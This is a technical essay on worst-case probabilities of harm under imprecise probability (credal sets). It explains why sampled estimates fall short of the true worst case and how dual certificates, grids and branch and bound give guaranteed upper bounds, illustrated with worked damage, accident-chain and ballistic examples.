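# Worst-case probabilities of harm: sampled estimates and guaranteed upper bounds

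## Upper probabilities, inner estimates and outer bounds

The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in a given set assigns to it. Risk analysts use it when they cannot settle on a single distribution. For example, an engineer may know the range and average of the loads on a bridge but not how often each load occurs. Many distributions fit what she knows, and the set of those she regards as possible is called her credal set. She can then ask how probable a collapse would be under the least favourable distribution in that set.

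Several fields work with this idea under different names. Statisticians who study imprecise probability write about credal sets, and operations researchers call the same object an "ambiguity set". *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces its use to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Engineers mostly want certification, which *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) defines as showing that the probability of failure stays within a tolerated level. It lists levels as different as one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic event in aviation and 5% for the collapse of a soil embankment in surface mining.

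In symbols, with K for the credal set and H for the harmful event, the upper probability is

sup { P(H) : P in K },

where the supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no member of K exceeds. If some member reaches that number, it is simply the maximum. Except in small cases, nobody can read it straight off the credal set. An analyst either tries out members or proves something about all of them at once, and the two approaches err in opposite directions.

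### Too low from inside, too high from outside

Suppose a system does an amount of damage X between 0 and 10. An analyst knows that the mean damage is at most 1, and she counts X ≥ 5 as harm. Her credal set contains all of the infinitely many distributions on the interval from 0 to 10 whose mean is at most 1.

Suppose she tries one of them, which gives probability 0.1 to damage 5, 0.25 to damage 2 and 0.65 to damage 0. Its mean is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it belongs to the set, and it gives harm a probability of 0.1. The upper probability is therefore at least 0.1. An inner estimate is a value that comes from some members of the credal set. Trying more members and keeping the largest value can raise the estimate, but never above the upper probability, as long as she computes each member's probability exactly. If she simulates the probabilities instead, noise can push the estimate over. In problems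 with many dimensions, estimates from random trials can stay very far below the upper probability.

She can also err on the high side by enlarging the set. If she allows the mean to be as high as 1.5, the new set contains all the old distributions and some extra ones, so its upper probability is at least as large as the one she wants. It is 0.3, as shown below. If she drops the limit on the mean altogether, a distribution with all its weight on damage 10 becomes possible and the upper probability is 1, a valid but useless bound. Loosening or dropping constraints in this way is called a relaxation. An outer bound is any value that she can prove to be at least the upper probability. It is sound if, given the stated credal set, the upper probability cannot exceed it.

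Montes, Miranda and Vicig (2018), in *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities*, deliberately build relaxations because some larger credal sets are much easier to compute with. They require the new set to contain the old one, so that it adds no information the analyst did not have. The resulting bounds can be much looser. Their *Outer Approximations of Coherent Lower Probabilities Using Belief Functions* gives an example with four possible outcomes, whose upper probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Replacing the credal set with a possibility measure, a very simple model in which an event's upper probability equals the highest upper probability among its outcomes, changes these values to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. All four are valid outer bounds, though the bound of 1 rules nothing out.

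How loose the bound is depends on the order in which the construction takes the outcomes. Montes and colleagues prove that the smallest bound over all orders equals the upper probability. The number of orders to check grows quickly, from at most 24 for four outcomes to more than 10^18 for twenty. But an analyst can stop after any number of them and keep the smallest bound so far, because every order gives a valid upper bound.

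### Why the worst case sits at a corner

Searching a credal set would be hopeless without some idea of where to look. Convexity supplies one. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and an extreme point is a member that is not itself a mixture of other members: a corner. If P and Q are distributions and the analyst mixes them with weights w and 1 − w, the mixture gives harm the probability

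w·P(H) + (1 − w)·Q(H).

This lies between P(H) and Q(H), so a mixture never beats the worse of its two ingredients.

Škulj (2018), in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions*, treats the case of finitely many outcomes, where a distribution is a list of probabilities and the credal set is a closed convex set of such lists. If finitely many constraints on expected values define the set, it is a polyhedron, and every member is a mixture of its finitely many corners. The maximum probability of harm therefore occurs at a corner. One of Škulj's examples has three outcomes and five corners. If the third outcome is the harmful one, the corners give it probabilities of 0.28, 0.23, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.48. The upper probability is 0.48, but an analyst who checked only the first four corners would get 0.28. Five corners are easy to check, but Škulj points out that in most cases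 the number of corners is very large.

The damage example has infinitely many corners, but they are simple ones. Owhadi and colleagues prove a general result of which this is a small instance: with a single constraint on the mean, the analyst loses nothing by looking only at distributions that put their weight on at most two points. A weight placed entirely on one point of the damage scale has to sit at 1 or below, and produces no harm. That leaves pairs, with a low value u below 1 and a high value v above it, weighted so that the mean is exactly 1. The weight on v must then be

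(1 − u) / (v − u).

If v is at least 5, this weight is the probability of harm. It grows as u or v falls, so the worst choice is u = 0 and v = 5, which puts probability 0.2 on damage 5 and 0.8 on damage 0.

The earlier trial distribution had its weight on three points, so it could not have been a corner. It is an even mixture of two corners. One is the worst case just found, which gives harm a probability of 0.2. The other puts 0.5 on damage 2 and 0.5 on damage 0, so it gives harm a probability of 0. The trial distribution's probability of harm is the average of the two, 0.1.

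Requiring the inputs to be independent generally makes the set of distributions non-convex, because a mixture of two distributions with independent inputs usually has dependent ones. The result of Owhadi and colleagues still applies, and two points per input are enough when the inputs are independent and there is one joint constraint on the mean. A maximum may also not exist. If the analyst had defined harm as X > 5 rather than X ≥ 5, no member of the set would reach 0.2. She could get about 0.1996 by putting the high value at 5.01, and could get as close to 0.2 as she liked by moving it closer to 5. The supremum, which is what matters for a safety decision, would still be 0.2.

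### A ceiling for every member at once

A search over corners settles the damage example because two numbers describe every corner that matters. In bigger problems the analyst needs a way to cover all the members without visiting them. Here it takes one line. Write I for the indicator of harm, which equals 1 when X ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. For every X from 0 to 10,

I ≤ X/5.

Below 5 the left side is 0 and the right side is not negative. From 5 upwards the left side is 1 and the right side is at least 1. Taking expected values under any distribution in the credal set gives

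P(X ≥ 5) = E[I] ≤ E[X]/5 ≤ 1/5.

So 0.2 is an outer bound, and since one member attains 0.2, it is the upper probability.

This is Markov's inequality, which Owhadi and colleagues use as their opening example. They illustrate it with someone who has a pound of play-dough and a seesaw that must balance at the mean. To get as much dough as possible at or beyond a certain mark on the right, she should put that dough exactly at the mark, where it has the least leverage, and the rest at the far left end, where it has the most.

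The general recipe is to choose two numbers a and b, with b not negative, such that a + bX is at least I for every X from 0 to 10. Because the mean is at most 1, every member P of the credal set and every valid choice of a and b then satisfy

P(X ≥ 5) ≤ a + b·E[X] ≤ a + b.

The left end depends only on the distribution and the right end only on the inequality, so any feasible distribution gives an inner estimate, any valid inequality gives an outer bound, and no inner estimate can exceed an outer bound. This fact is called weak duality. In optimization, the search over distributions is the primal problem, the search over inequalities is the dual problem, and an inequality that proves an outer bound is a dual certificate. Anyone who receives the certificate can check it without repeating the search. Here, it is enough to check that the line is at least 0 at X = 0 and at least 1 at X = 5, because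 the line never slopes downwards.

The optimization gap is the difference between the best inner estimate and the best outer bound found so far. With the trial distribution and the certificate X/5, the gap is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. All of it comes from damage 2, where X/5 is 0.4 but the indicator is 0. The trial distribution has a weight of 0.25 there, and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. At damage 0 and damage 5, X/5 equals the indicator, so moving the weight from damage 2 to those two points without changing the mean closes the gap.

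Kuhn and colleagues apply the same method to far more general credal sets. They call the search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem". It has finitely many constraints but infinitely many unknowns, because the distribution is over a continuous range. Its dual has finitely many unknowns (here a and b) and infinitely many constraints (one for each value of X). They solve many instances exactly, as above, by constructing a distribution and a certificate whose values coincide.

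### Stopping before the end

Real computations often stop before the gap closes, and it matters a great deal which side they stop on. The lines that pass through height 1 at X = 5 have b = (1 − a)/5, so the bound a + b equals 0.2 + 0.8a. An analyst might start at a = 1, where the bound is trivially 1, and work downwards. If she runs out of time at a = 0.125, she has proved that the probability of harm is at most 0.3. This bound is valid, though 50% higher than the upper probability of 0.2. If she had instead spent the same time on the primal side and stopped at the trial distribution, she would have 0.1, half the upper probability, and could not tell from that number alone that it was too low.

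An unfinished dual search still gives a guaranteed upper bound, but only if its inequality holds for every X. An analyst who checks the inequality only at some values is sampling again and can miss a violation. Suppose she tests the line X/6 at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The inequality holds at each of these values, and the line would put the probability of harm at no more than 1/6, or about 0.167. But at X = 5 the line reaches only 0.83, so the inequality fails, and the distribution with probability 0.2 on damage 5 exceeds the supposed bound.

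Branch and bound combines inner estimates with outer bounds. The analyst splits the search space into parts, computes a rough outer bound for each, and discards the parts whose bound is below her best inner estimate. In the damage example, the space consists of the pairs with u between 0 and 1 and v between 5 and 10. Over the whole space, the numerator of (1 − u)/(v − u) is at most 1 and the denominator is at least 4, so 0.25 is an outer bound. She then splits the space at u = 0.5. In the upper half the numerator is at most 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.125. If she already has an inner estimate of 0.2, she can discard that half. In the lower half the denominator is at least 4.5, so the overall bound drops to about 0.222. Splitting the lower half at u = 0.25 reduces it to about 0.211. She can stop at any stage and still have a valid outer bound.

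Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a physical case that has higher stakes, in which a steel ball 1.778 mm across is fired at a steel plate. They take the gunner's point of view, so failure means that the ball does not go through. A fitted formula gives the size of the hole from the plate's thickness, the angle and the speed. The gunner knows the range of each input, that the inputs are independent, and that the mean hole area lies between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². One member of this credal set gives every input a uniform distribution, and its probability of failure is 3.8%. A genetic algorithm searched the set for distributions with a higher probability of failure and found one at 37.9%, about ten times as much. That distribution mixes the thinnest plate (weight 0.621) with the thickest (weight 0.379), both struck head-on at the speed where the ball just fails to pierce the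 thickest.

Owhadi and colleagues present 37.9% as the optimal upper bound, but they put a special mark over the equals sign to show that the number comes from an algorithm, not a theorem. They are right to be cautious, because the number comes from a member of the credal set and is therefore strictly an inner estimate. It may well be the exact answer, since wider searches, with more points per input, ended at the same kind of two-point distribution. Their other results give a proven upper bound. They relax the problem by dropping the formula and keeping only how much each input can change the hole area. For this larger credal set, McDiarmid's classical inequality gives a bound of 66.4%, and their own theorem gives the exact upper probability, 43.7%. The upper probability in the original problem therefore lies between 37.9% and 43.7%.

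### Safe, unsafe, undecided

Let t be the highest probability of harm that the analyst will tolerate, and let the safety requirement be that the upper probability is at most t. With an inner estimate and an outer bound in hand, there are three possible verdicts:

- The system is safe if the outer bound is at most t.
- It is unsafe if the inner estimate exceeds t.
- Otherwise the question is undecided.

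For the damage example the verdicts come out as follows, first with the unfinished computations and then with the finished ones.

| Threshold t | Inner estimate 0.1, outer bound 0.3 | Both at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.15 | undecided | unsafe |
| 0.25 | undecided | safe |
| 0.35 | safe | safe |

An inner estimate can show that a system is unsafe, because a single member above t is a counterexample, but it can't show that the system is safe, because an untried member may still be above t. A verifier, the procedure that checks a system against a safety specification, therefore needs an outer bound before it can issue a guarantee. With a threshold of 40%, the proven figures leave the gunner's problem undecided, though someone who mistook the 37.9% for a guarantee would have certified the gun.

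Under this rule, "unsafe" means that the credal set contains a distribution that breaks the limit, even if that distribution is not the true one. Owhadi and colleagues reserve the word for something stronger. They also compute the lowest probability of failure in the credal set, and they "de-certify" a system only if that exceeds the tolerated level. If the lowest value is within the limit and the highest is not, they answer "cannot decide". In the damage example the lowest value is 0, since the system might never do any damage, so at a threshold of 0.15 they would answer "cannot decide" where the rule above gives "unsafe". The two approaches differ in how they treat ignorance. The rule above is the natural one for an analyst who must show that a system is acceptable, because she has not shown this while a breach remains possible.

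Their "cannot decide" result calls for a different remedy. More computing can close an optimization gap, but only more information can shrink the credal set. When Owhadi and colleagues add the assumption that the median speed of the ball lies at the middle of its range, the value their search finds falls from 37.9% to 30.0%. If they fix the angle at its maximum instead, it falls to 28.0%. That is still far above the 3.8% for the uniform distribution, and they attribute the difference to how little the assumptions rule out, not to a fault in the method. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) also ties the tightness of the bounds to the information that defines the set.

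### Sound, given the credal set

Every bound so far assumes that the true distribution belongs to the credal set. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic Impact* (2022) states that a system is provably safe or unsafe only if the information behind the set is valid. In the damage example, if the analyst believed the mean damage to be at most 1 but it is actually 2, the probability of harm can be as high as 0.4. Her certificate for 0.2 is still a correct proof, but it applies only to distributions with a mean of at most 1.

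Owhadi and colleagues list ordinary ways this happens: someone applies a physical law outside its range, misreads an experiment, or trusts an expert who is wrong. They recommend testing how strongly the bounds depend on each assumption and spending effort on the assumptions that matter most. In the damage example, the bound is proportional to the assumed mean. An experiment can also show that a credal set is wrong by producing a result that no member of the set allows.

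Shrinking the set to get a tighter upper probability makes the danger worse. Kuhn and colleagues note that constraints on means and variances let in many implausible distributions, which led researchers to build sets around a reference distribution, usually one taken from past data. A radius limits how far members of the set may depart from the reference. For one large family of such sets, including those that measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they prove that the upper probability of an event depends only on the radius and on the event's probability under the reference. The upper probability is never below the reference value, but if the reference value is 0, the upper probability is also 0, whatever the radius, because no member may give positive probability to an event that the reference rules out. An analyst who builds her credal set this way from a thousand past runs,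 none of which ended in harm, will obtain a sound upper probability of harm of zero.

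## A ten-step accident chain: how far random sampling falls short

The damage example had one uncertain quantity, and two numbers described every corner that mattered. Analysts more often face many uncertain quantities, and they commonly try random combinations and keep the worst result. An invented example, simple enough to solve by hand, shows how far that result can fall short of the true worst case.

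An accident happens only if ten things all go wrong. The ten steps are independent, and all the analyst knows about each is that its probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If p1, ..., p10 are the ten probabilities, then

P(H) = p1 × p2 × ... × p10.

Her credal set contains one distribution for each choice of the ten numbers. The product is largest when all ten are 0.5, so the upper probability is 0.5^10 = 1/1024, or about 9.8 in 10,000. She tolerates at most 5 in 10,000, so by the three-verdict rule the system is unsafe.

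### A thousand random draws

Suppose she overlooks the easy answer and has a computer pick each of the ten numbers uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5. She computes the product exactly for each set of ten, so every result is a valid inner estimate. The average result is 0.3^10, about 0.06 in 10,000, which is 165 times lower than the true worst case.

A draw comes within a factor of two of the upper probability only if all ten numbers are high together, with a geometric mean of at least 0.467. For a step with probability p, let x = ln(0.5/p) measure how far the step falls short of its maximum. The draw succeeds if the ten values of x add up to at most ln 2. When p is uniform between 0.1 and 0.5, x has density 1.25·e^(−x) from 0 to ln 5, which is 1.25 times the density of a standard exponential waiting time. The chance of success is therefore 1.25^10 times the chance that ten such waiting times add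 up to at most ln 2. The latter is the probability that a Poisson count with mean ln 2 reaches ten or more, about 3.76 × 10^−9. Multiplying by 1.25^10 ≈ 9.31 gives 3.5 × 10^−8, or 3.5 in 100 million.

The number of steps is what makes the chance so small:

| Steps | Upper probability | Chance that one draw comes within a factor of two | Draws needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 1 |
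| 2 | 0.25 | 24% | 3 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.23% | about 300 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0000035% | about 20 million |

With 1,000 draws, the same calculation gives a median of about 1.2 in 10,000 for the highest result, an eighth of the upper probability. This is well below the analyst's threshold of 5 in 10,000, so she passes the system. The chance that any of her 1,000 draws exceeds the threshold is about 1 in 40,000. With a million draws, the highest result would typically be 3.8 in 10,000, and she would still pass the system. She would need about 27 million draws for an even chance of finding one above the threshold.

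Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, measured the same effect in a problem they could also solve by hand. The problem is to choose a design that keeps a cost low when the cost also depends on several uncertain numbers, each between −1 and 1. For the best design, the cost is minus the square of the largest uncertain number (ignoring signs), so the true worst-case cost is 0, reached when all the numbers are zero. With a million uniform draws, the sampled value was off by about 0.25 for 20 uncertain numbers and about 0.5 for 50. The chance that 20 random numbers all lie within 0.5 of zero is 0.5^20, about one in a million, so the closest of a million draws gets to about 0.5 from zero, and the error is the square of that, 0.25.

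### When checking one corner is enough

The analyst can find the accident chain's worst-case probability without a search. Each of the ten factors is between 0 and 0.5, so no member of the credal set can give a product above 0.5^10. The member with all ten probabilities at 0.5 attains that value, so a single evaluation gives both the inner estimate and the outer bound.

The shortcut depends on the probability of harm rising with every parameter. If she knows only that each parameter affects the result linearly while the others stay fixed, some corner still gives the maximum, but she may not know which. There are 1,024 corners with ten parameters, more than a million with twenty, and more than 10^30 with a hundred.

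Checking only the corners can also miss the maximum. Suppose harm occurs when exactly one of two valves opens, and both open independently with the same unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of harm is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.18 at both ends of the range and 0.5 in the middle. In the cost function of Assif P. K. and colleagues, the corners of the cube also give the lowest cost for the best design.

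The upper probability would also change if the analyst learned that the ten probabilities average at most 0.3. The all-0.5 corner would no longer belong to the credal set, and the upper probability would fall to 0.3^10. Her old bound would remain sound, but it would be 165 times too high. Losing the independence assumption would be much more serious, because the old bound could then be too low. If one common cause can trigger all ten steps together, the upper probability is 0.5, which is 512 times the old bound.

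### What a thousand draws do guarantee

Random sampling does come with a theorem. Fix a small fraction ε and consider the worst ε of all possible draws, as weighted by the distribution she samples from. If more than ε of the weight lies above her sampled maximum, then all N draws must have missed that worst part. Each misses it with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that they all do is (1 − ε)^N. If she wants this chance to be at most β, she needs

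(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or equivalently N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With N = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the smallest ε that satisfies this is 1 − 0.01^(1/1000), or 0.0046. She can be 99% confident that at most 0.46% of the sampling distribution lies above the largest value she saw.

Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, credit the formula to two groups who derived it independently in the 1990s. It requires few samples, and the number doesn't depend on how many uncertain parameters there are. By comparison, the standard Chernoff bound requires about 125,000 samples to estimate the weight of a fixed set of bad cases to within 0.46% at the same confidence.

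But the formula limits only how much of the sampling distribution lies above the sampled maximum, not how far above it the worst case may be. In the accident chain, draws above the threshold of 5 in 10,000 make up about 2.5 × 10^−8 of the distribution, many thousands of times less than the 0.46% the formula allows. With twenty steps, 1,000 draws would typically reach only about one five-hundredth of the upper probability, and the formula would still give 0.46%. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a small share above the sampled maximum does not imply that the sampled maximum is close to the true one.

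Their numerical example illustrates this, though they present it for a different purpose. A control system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and it is stable if every root of a certain polynomial has a negative real part. They drew 4,603 random parameter settings, enough for ε = 0.001 at 99% confidence. The system was stable in all of them, and the largest real part of any root was −0.0000042. They conclude that, with a small risk of instability, the designer can allow a parameter range with at least 6.25 million times the volume of the range known to be stable. But earlier in the example they note that the polynomial's constant term is zero when the first parameter is 0.01. The polynomial then has a root at zero, so the system is not stable. The settings with that value form a slice of zero volume, which uniform sampling will practically never hit. Their probabilistic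 statement is correct, but it would be false to say that the system is stable throughout the range.

Loose naming makes it easier to mistake a sampled estimate for a guaranteed bound. *R-RoMulOC* is a software toolbox for analysing uncertain control systems. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes a function for "worst-case performance estimation" that returns the worst performance among the random samples. The definition is clear enough, but an engineer who sees only the output could easily read it as a bound.

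### Why control engineers turned to sampling

The papers that introduced these methods knowingly gave up certainty. Many problems in robust control, the design of controllers that must work across a range of conditions, are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity* (Khargonekar and Tikku, 1996) proposed accepting conclusions with high confidence instead of guaranteed ones. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) derived explicit sample sizes and stressed how much smaller they were than the classical ones.

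Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, extended the idea from checking a system to designing one. The designer draws N possible conditions, called scenarios, at random and finds the best design that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the problem is convex, the design will probably also satisfy them in nearly all the conditions she did not draw. They call such a design robust in a "risk-adjusted sense".

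Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the sample size for a problem with d decision variables:

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d).

This simplifies a sharper condition on a binomial sum, which reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β when d = 1. The accident chain has d = 1 because finding the largest sampled value means choosing a single number, the smallest one that is at least as large as every sample.

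The required number of scenarios depends on β only through its logarithm, so high confidence takes few extra scenarios. In one example from Campi and colleagues, a designer wants a compensator that reduces noise in a system with uncertain parameters. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−10, she needs 5,206 scenarios, and the design keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the possible systems. They treat a β of 10^−10 as zero in practice, which is fair. But lowering β only makes the 1% statement more certain, and does not reduce the 1% or limit how large the variance can be in those systems.

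Sampling can save computing time. It can also avoid excessive conservatism, since a method that protects against every case in a generous range may force the designer to accept a poor or expensive controller. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that worst-case design can even be the more dangerous choice. They start from the fact that the assumed range may leave out real cases. In a simple model of a draining tank, for example, one coefficient grows without limit as the liquid level approaches zero, so any bounded range for it excludes some levels.

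Chen and colleagues then compare two controllers for a system with two uncertain parameters. The assumed range lets each parameter vary by 17 on either side of its nominal value. Controller A keeps the system stable throughout this range, and controller B does so in 99.98% of it. They then suppose that the parameters actually follow normal distributions, under which 9% of cases fall outside the range. Controller A now fails with probability 2.3%, 112 times B's failure probability. In a second setting the ratio is about 22,000.

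The arithmetic is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Their formulas show that A can handle variations of up to 17.5 in both parameters and B variations of up to 16.7. The assumed range of 17 happens to fall between these limits. With a range of 16.5, both controllers would have passed the worst-case analysis. B's advantage also comes from its behavior outside the range, which neither a proof nor a sample confined to the range would have tested. The example is a good reason to doubt a credal set and to look at what happens just beyond it, but not to treat a sampled maximum as a bound.

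### The choice of sampling distribution

Chen and colleagues could compute those failure probabilities only because they assumed normal distributions for the parameters. The analyst of the accident chain knows only that each probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and nothing in her credal set makes one value in that range more likely than another. She added the uniform distribution herself, and the 0.46% depends on it.

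She could have sampled from a different distribution. Drawing the logarithms of the probabilities uniformly, a common choice for small probabilities, would have lowered the chance of a draw coming within a factor of two of the worst case from 3.5 in 100 million to about 6 in 100 billion. If she had instead tossed a coin to set each step's probability to 0.1 or 0.5, one draw in 1,024 would have hit the worst case exactly, and 1,000 draws would have found it with probability 62%. The credal set and the guarantee of 0.46% at 99% confidence are the same in all three cases.

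Bai and colleagues point out that the estimated probability of the bad cases is 0 if the sampling distribution puts no weight on them and 1 if it puts all its weight there. Without some reasoning behind the choice of distribution, they call the number "meaningless". Assif P. K. and colleagues describe the same danger as "holes" in the sampling distribution. If the worst case lies in a region with no weight, sampling will never find it, however long it runs.

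Bai and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of smooth sampling densities, the uniform distribution needs the fewest samples to guarantee a sampled maximum close to the true one for every function that changes at no more than a given rate. That makes it a sensible default for a search. However, the required number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the parameters are uniformly distributed.

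According to Campi and colleagues, the sampling distribution can describe either how likely each condition is or how much importance the designer attaches to it. The first reading suits many engineering problems. For example, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which applies the scenario approach to control, assumes that the uncertain parameter comes from a probability distribution and draws its scenarios from that distribution. If the assumption holds, "at most 1% of conditions" describes how often trouble will occur.

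It helps much less with an upper probability. If the analyst knew that the ten step probabilities came from independent uniform distributions, she could average over them to get a single probability of harm, 0.3^10, and would not need a credal set. Otherwise, only the second reading remains, and the 0.46% measures her own weights, so a regulator who weights the corner more heavily has no reason to accept that figure.

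### Turning evaluations into an outer bound

Evaluations at separate points can support a guaranteed bound if the analyst also knows how fast the probability of harm can change between them. With a Lipschitz constant L, the probability of harm changes by at most L·r when no input moves by more than r. In the chain, a small change in one step's probability changes the product by that amount times the product of the other nine factors, which is at most 0.5^9. If all ten move at once, the effects add up, so L = 10 × 0.5^9, or about 0.0195.

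She now divides each of the ten ranges into m equal parts, giving m^10 cells, and evaluates the product at the centre of each cell. No point in a cell differs from the centre by more than 0.2/m in any coordinate, so the largest centre value plus 0.0195 × 0.2/m is a sound outer bound. The following table gives probabilities per 10,000. The upper probability is 9.8 per 10,000.

| Parts per range | Evaluations | Largest value found | Outer bound |
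|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 39.1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.05 | 20.6 |
| 4 | about 1 million | 3.41 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 6.49 | 10.4 |
| 40 | about 10^16 | 8.83 | 9.81 |

The run in the second row used 1,024 evaluations, about as many as the 1,000 random draws, and found a similar largest value, but it also gave a proven ceiling of 20.6. At her threshold of 5 the verdict is "undecided", whereas random sampling led her to pass an unsafe system. If she could tolerate 25 in 10,000, the same evaluations would prove the system safe.

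The method needs far more computation to give a precise bound. To get the added margin below 1 in 10,000, she needs cells about 0.01 wide, which means dividing each range into 40 parts and running 40^10 evaluations. At a billion evaluations a second, that takes about four months. Branch and bound would avoid most of these evaluations here, but it does not save as many in every problem.

The bound is also only as reliable as L. She derived L from the formula for the product and the fact that no step's probability exceeds 0.5. If she had instead estimated L from the steepest change among a set of samples, L would itself be an inner estimate, and the resulting "bound" could be too low.

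*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) shows that random draws can replace the grid under a second assumption, that the sampling distribution puts at least a known weight on every neighbourhood of a given size. Under uniform sampling in the chain, the points within r of any given point, even a corner, carry a weight of at least (r/0.4)^10. If the upper probability exceeded the sampled maximum by more than L·r, every point within r of the worst case would also have a probability above the sampled maximum. After 1,000 draws she is 99% confident that such points carry at most 0.46% of the weight, so r can be at most about 0.233 and the excess at most 0.0195 × 0.233, or about 46 in 10,000. Adding the sampled maximum of 1.2 in 10,000 gives an upper bound of about 47 in 10,000.

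This limits the height of the excess, which the sample-size formula alone could not do. But the bound is more than twice as high as the one from the 1,024-point grid, and it holds only with 99% confidence. For a margin of 1 in 10,000, the random version would need about 4 × 10^19 draws, nearly 4,000 times as many evaluations as a grid would need for the same margin. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that the required number of draws grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters, which they call the curse of dimensionality.

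Assif P. K. and colleagues use a related covering argument for problems in which someone must also choose a design and the problem may not be convex. They select a finite set of designs such that every other design behaves almost like one of them, and call the smallest possible size of such a set the covering number. The chance of a sampled value that is too low by a given tolerance is then at most

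(covering number) × e^(−m·p),

where m is now the number of samples and p is the smallest weight, over all designs, of the conditions that would expose the error. The covering number matters little, because the required m depends only on its logarithm. The trouble lies in p, which appears in the denominator of the required m. For a single fixed design the covering number is 1, and in the accident chain the weight of draws within a factor of two of the upper probability is 3.5 × 10^−8. For 99% confidence of landing there she needs about 130 million draws.

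### Replacing the credal set by a finite list

All these methods rely on describing each member of the chain's credal set with ten numbers. In general the members are arbitrary distributions, and an analyst might hope to approximate them with a finite list. Troffaes (2009), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, works out how long the list may have to be. He measures the distance between two distributions by summing the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. A list approximates the credal set to within δ if every member of the set is within δ of some distribution on the list, and every distribution on the list is within δ of some member.

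Such a list gives an outer bound, because an event's probability differs by at most δ between any member and its nearest neighbour on the list. The event's upper probability is therefore at most its largest probability on the list plus δ. Troffaes constructs a list by rounding each distribution to a regular grid, and proves that for n outcomes it needs at most "n(1 + 1/δ) choose n − 1" entries.

This number grows very quickly, and doubling the number of outcomes raises it far more than halving δ. For δ = 0.1 it is about 10^4 with four outcomes, 10^10 with eight and 10^44 with thirty-two. Rare accidents need a much smaller δ, since a bound that adds 0.1 is useless when the tolerated probability is 5 in 10,000. With δ = 0.0001, even four outcomes allow for about 10^13 entries. The accident chain has 1,024 outcomes, one for each combination of steps that happen or don't. Troffaes's table already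 gives about 10^731 for about 630 outcomes and a δ as coarse as 0.2.

Troffaes calls this result "quite depressing", but adds that the list lengths are upper limits under very weak assumptions and that a credal set with more structure may need a far shorter list. He is mainly interested in decisions. If the approximation changes losses by a relative error of at most ε and probabilities by at most δ, the best options in the original problem remain within about 2(ε + δ) of the best in the approximate one. The approximation therefore does little harm to the decision if the list is short enough to use.

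He also finds a way to shorten it. If the decision maker compares options in pairs and rejects one only when another is better under every member of the credal set, it is enough to approximate the extreme points of the set's closed convex hull, which can be far fewer than the members. This does not work for the stricter rule that keeps an option only if it is the best under at least one member, because the best option under a mixture of extreme points may not be the best under any one of them.

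Troffaes ends by raising the possibility of drawing members of the credal set at random and solving the decision problem for each. He hopes a large enough sample will recover all the optimal options, but leaves open how large it must be.

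## Two-level Monte Carlo: when each probability is itself estimated

For the accident chain, the analyst could calculate the probability of harm exactly for every combination she tried. For most real systems, she can only estimate it by running a simulator many times and counting how often the simulation ends in harm. Searching a credal set then takes two loops, a method called two-level Monte Carlo. The outer loop picks distributions from the set, and the inner loop draws outcomes from each. The share of harmful outcomes estimates that distribution's probability of harm, and she reports the largest share she finds.

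The method requires a lot of computation, because drawing n outcomes from each of m distributions takes m × n simulations (Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock, 2019, *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*). It is still used, for example in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026), which searches over a credal set and runs ordinary simulations at each step to estimate the value of further medical research.

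### Two errors with opposite signs

An incomplete search makes the reported maximum too low, as it did for the accident chain. One of Iskandar's results shows how large this error can be even when there is hardly any noise. A health service must choose between two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy, and Iskandar computes the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning every uncertain quantity before choosing. The evidence allows twelve distributions, and the credal set contains all their mixtures. The highest value at any of the twelve is £349 per patient. A linear program finds that the maximum over the whole set is £514, at a mixture of two of the twelve. The standard errors are only about £2 to £4, so nearly all of the £165 difference comes from checking only the twelve distributions and not their mixtures.

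A probability of harm would not have this problem, because under a mixture of two distributions it is never higher than the larger of its values under each. The value of perfect information is concave, so it can be higher under a mixture than under either distribution. But Iskandar also uses a grid of values to cover one continuous quantity, a correlation between −0.4 and 0.4, and warns that such a grid can understate the range of results for any target quantity.

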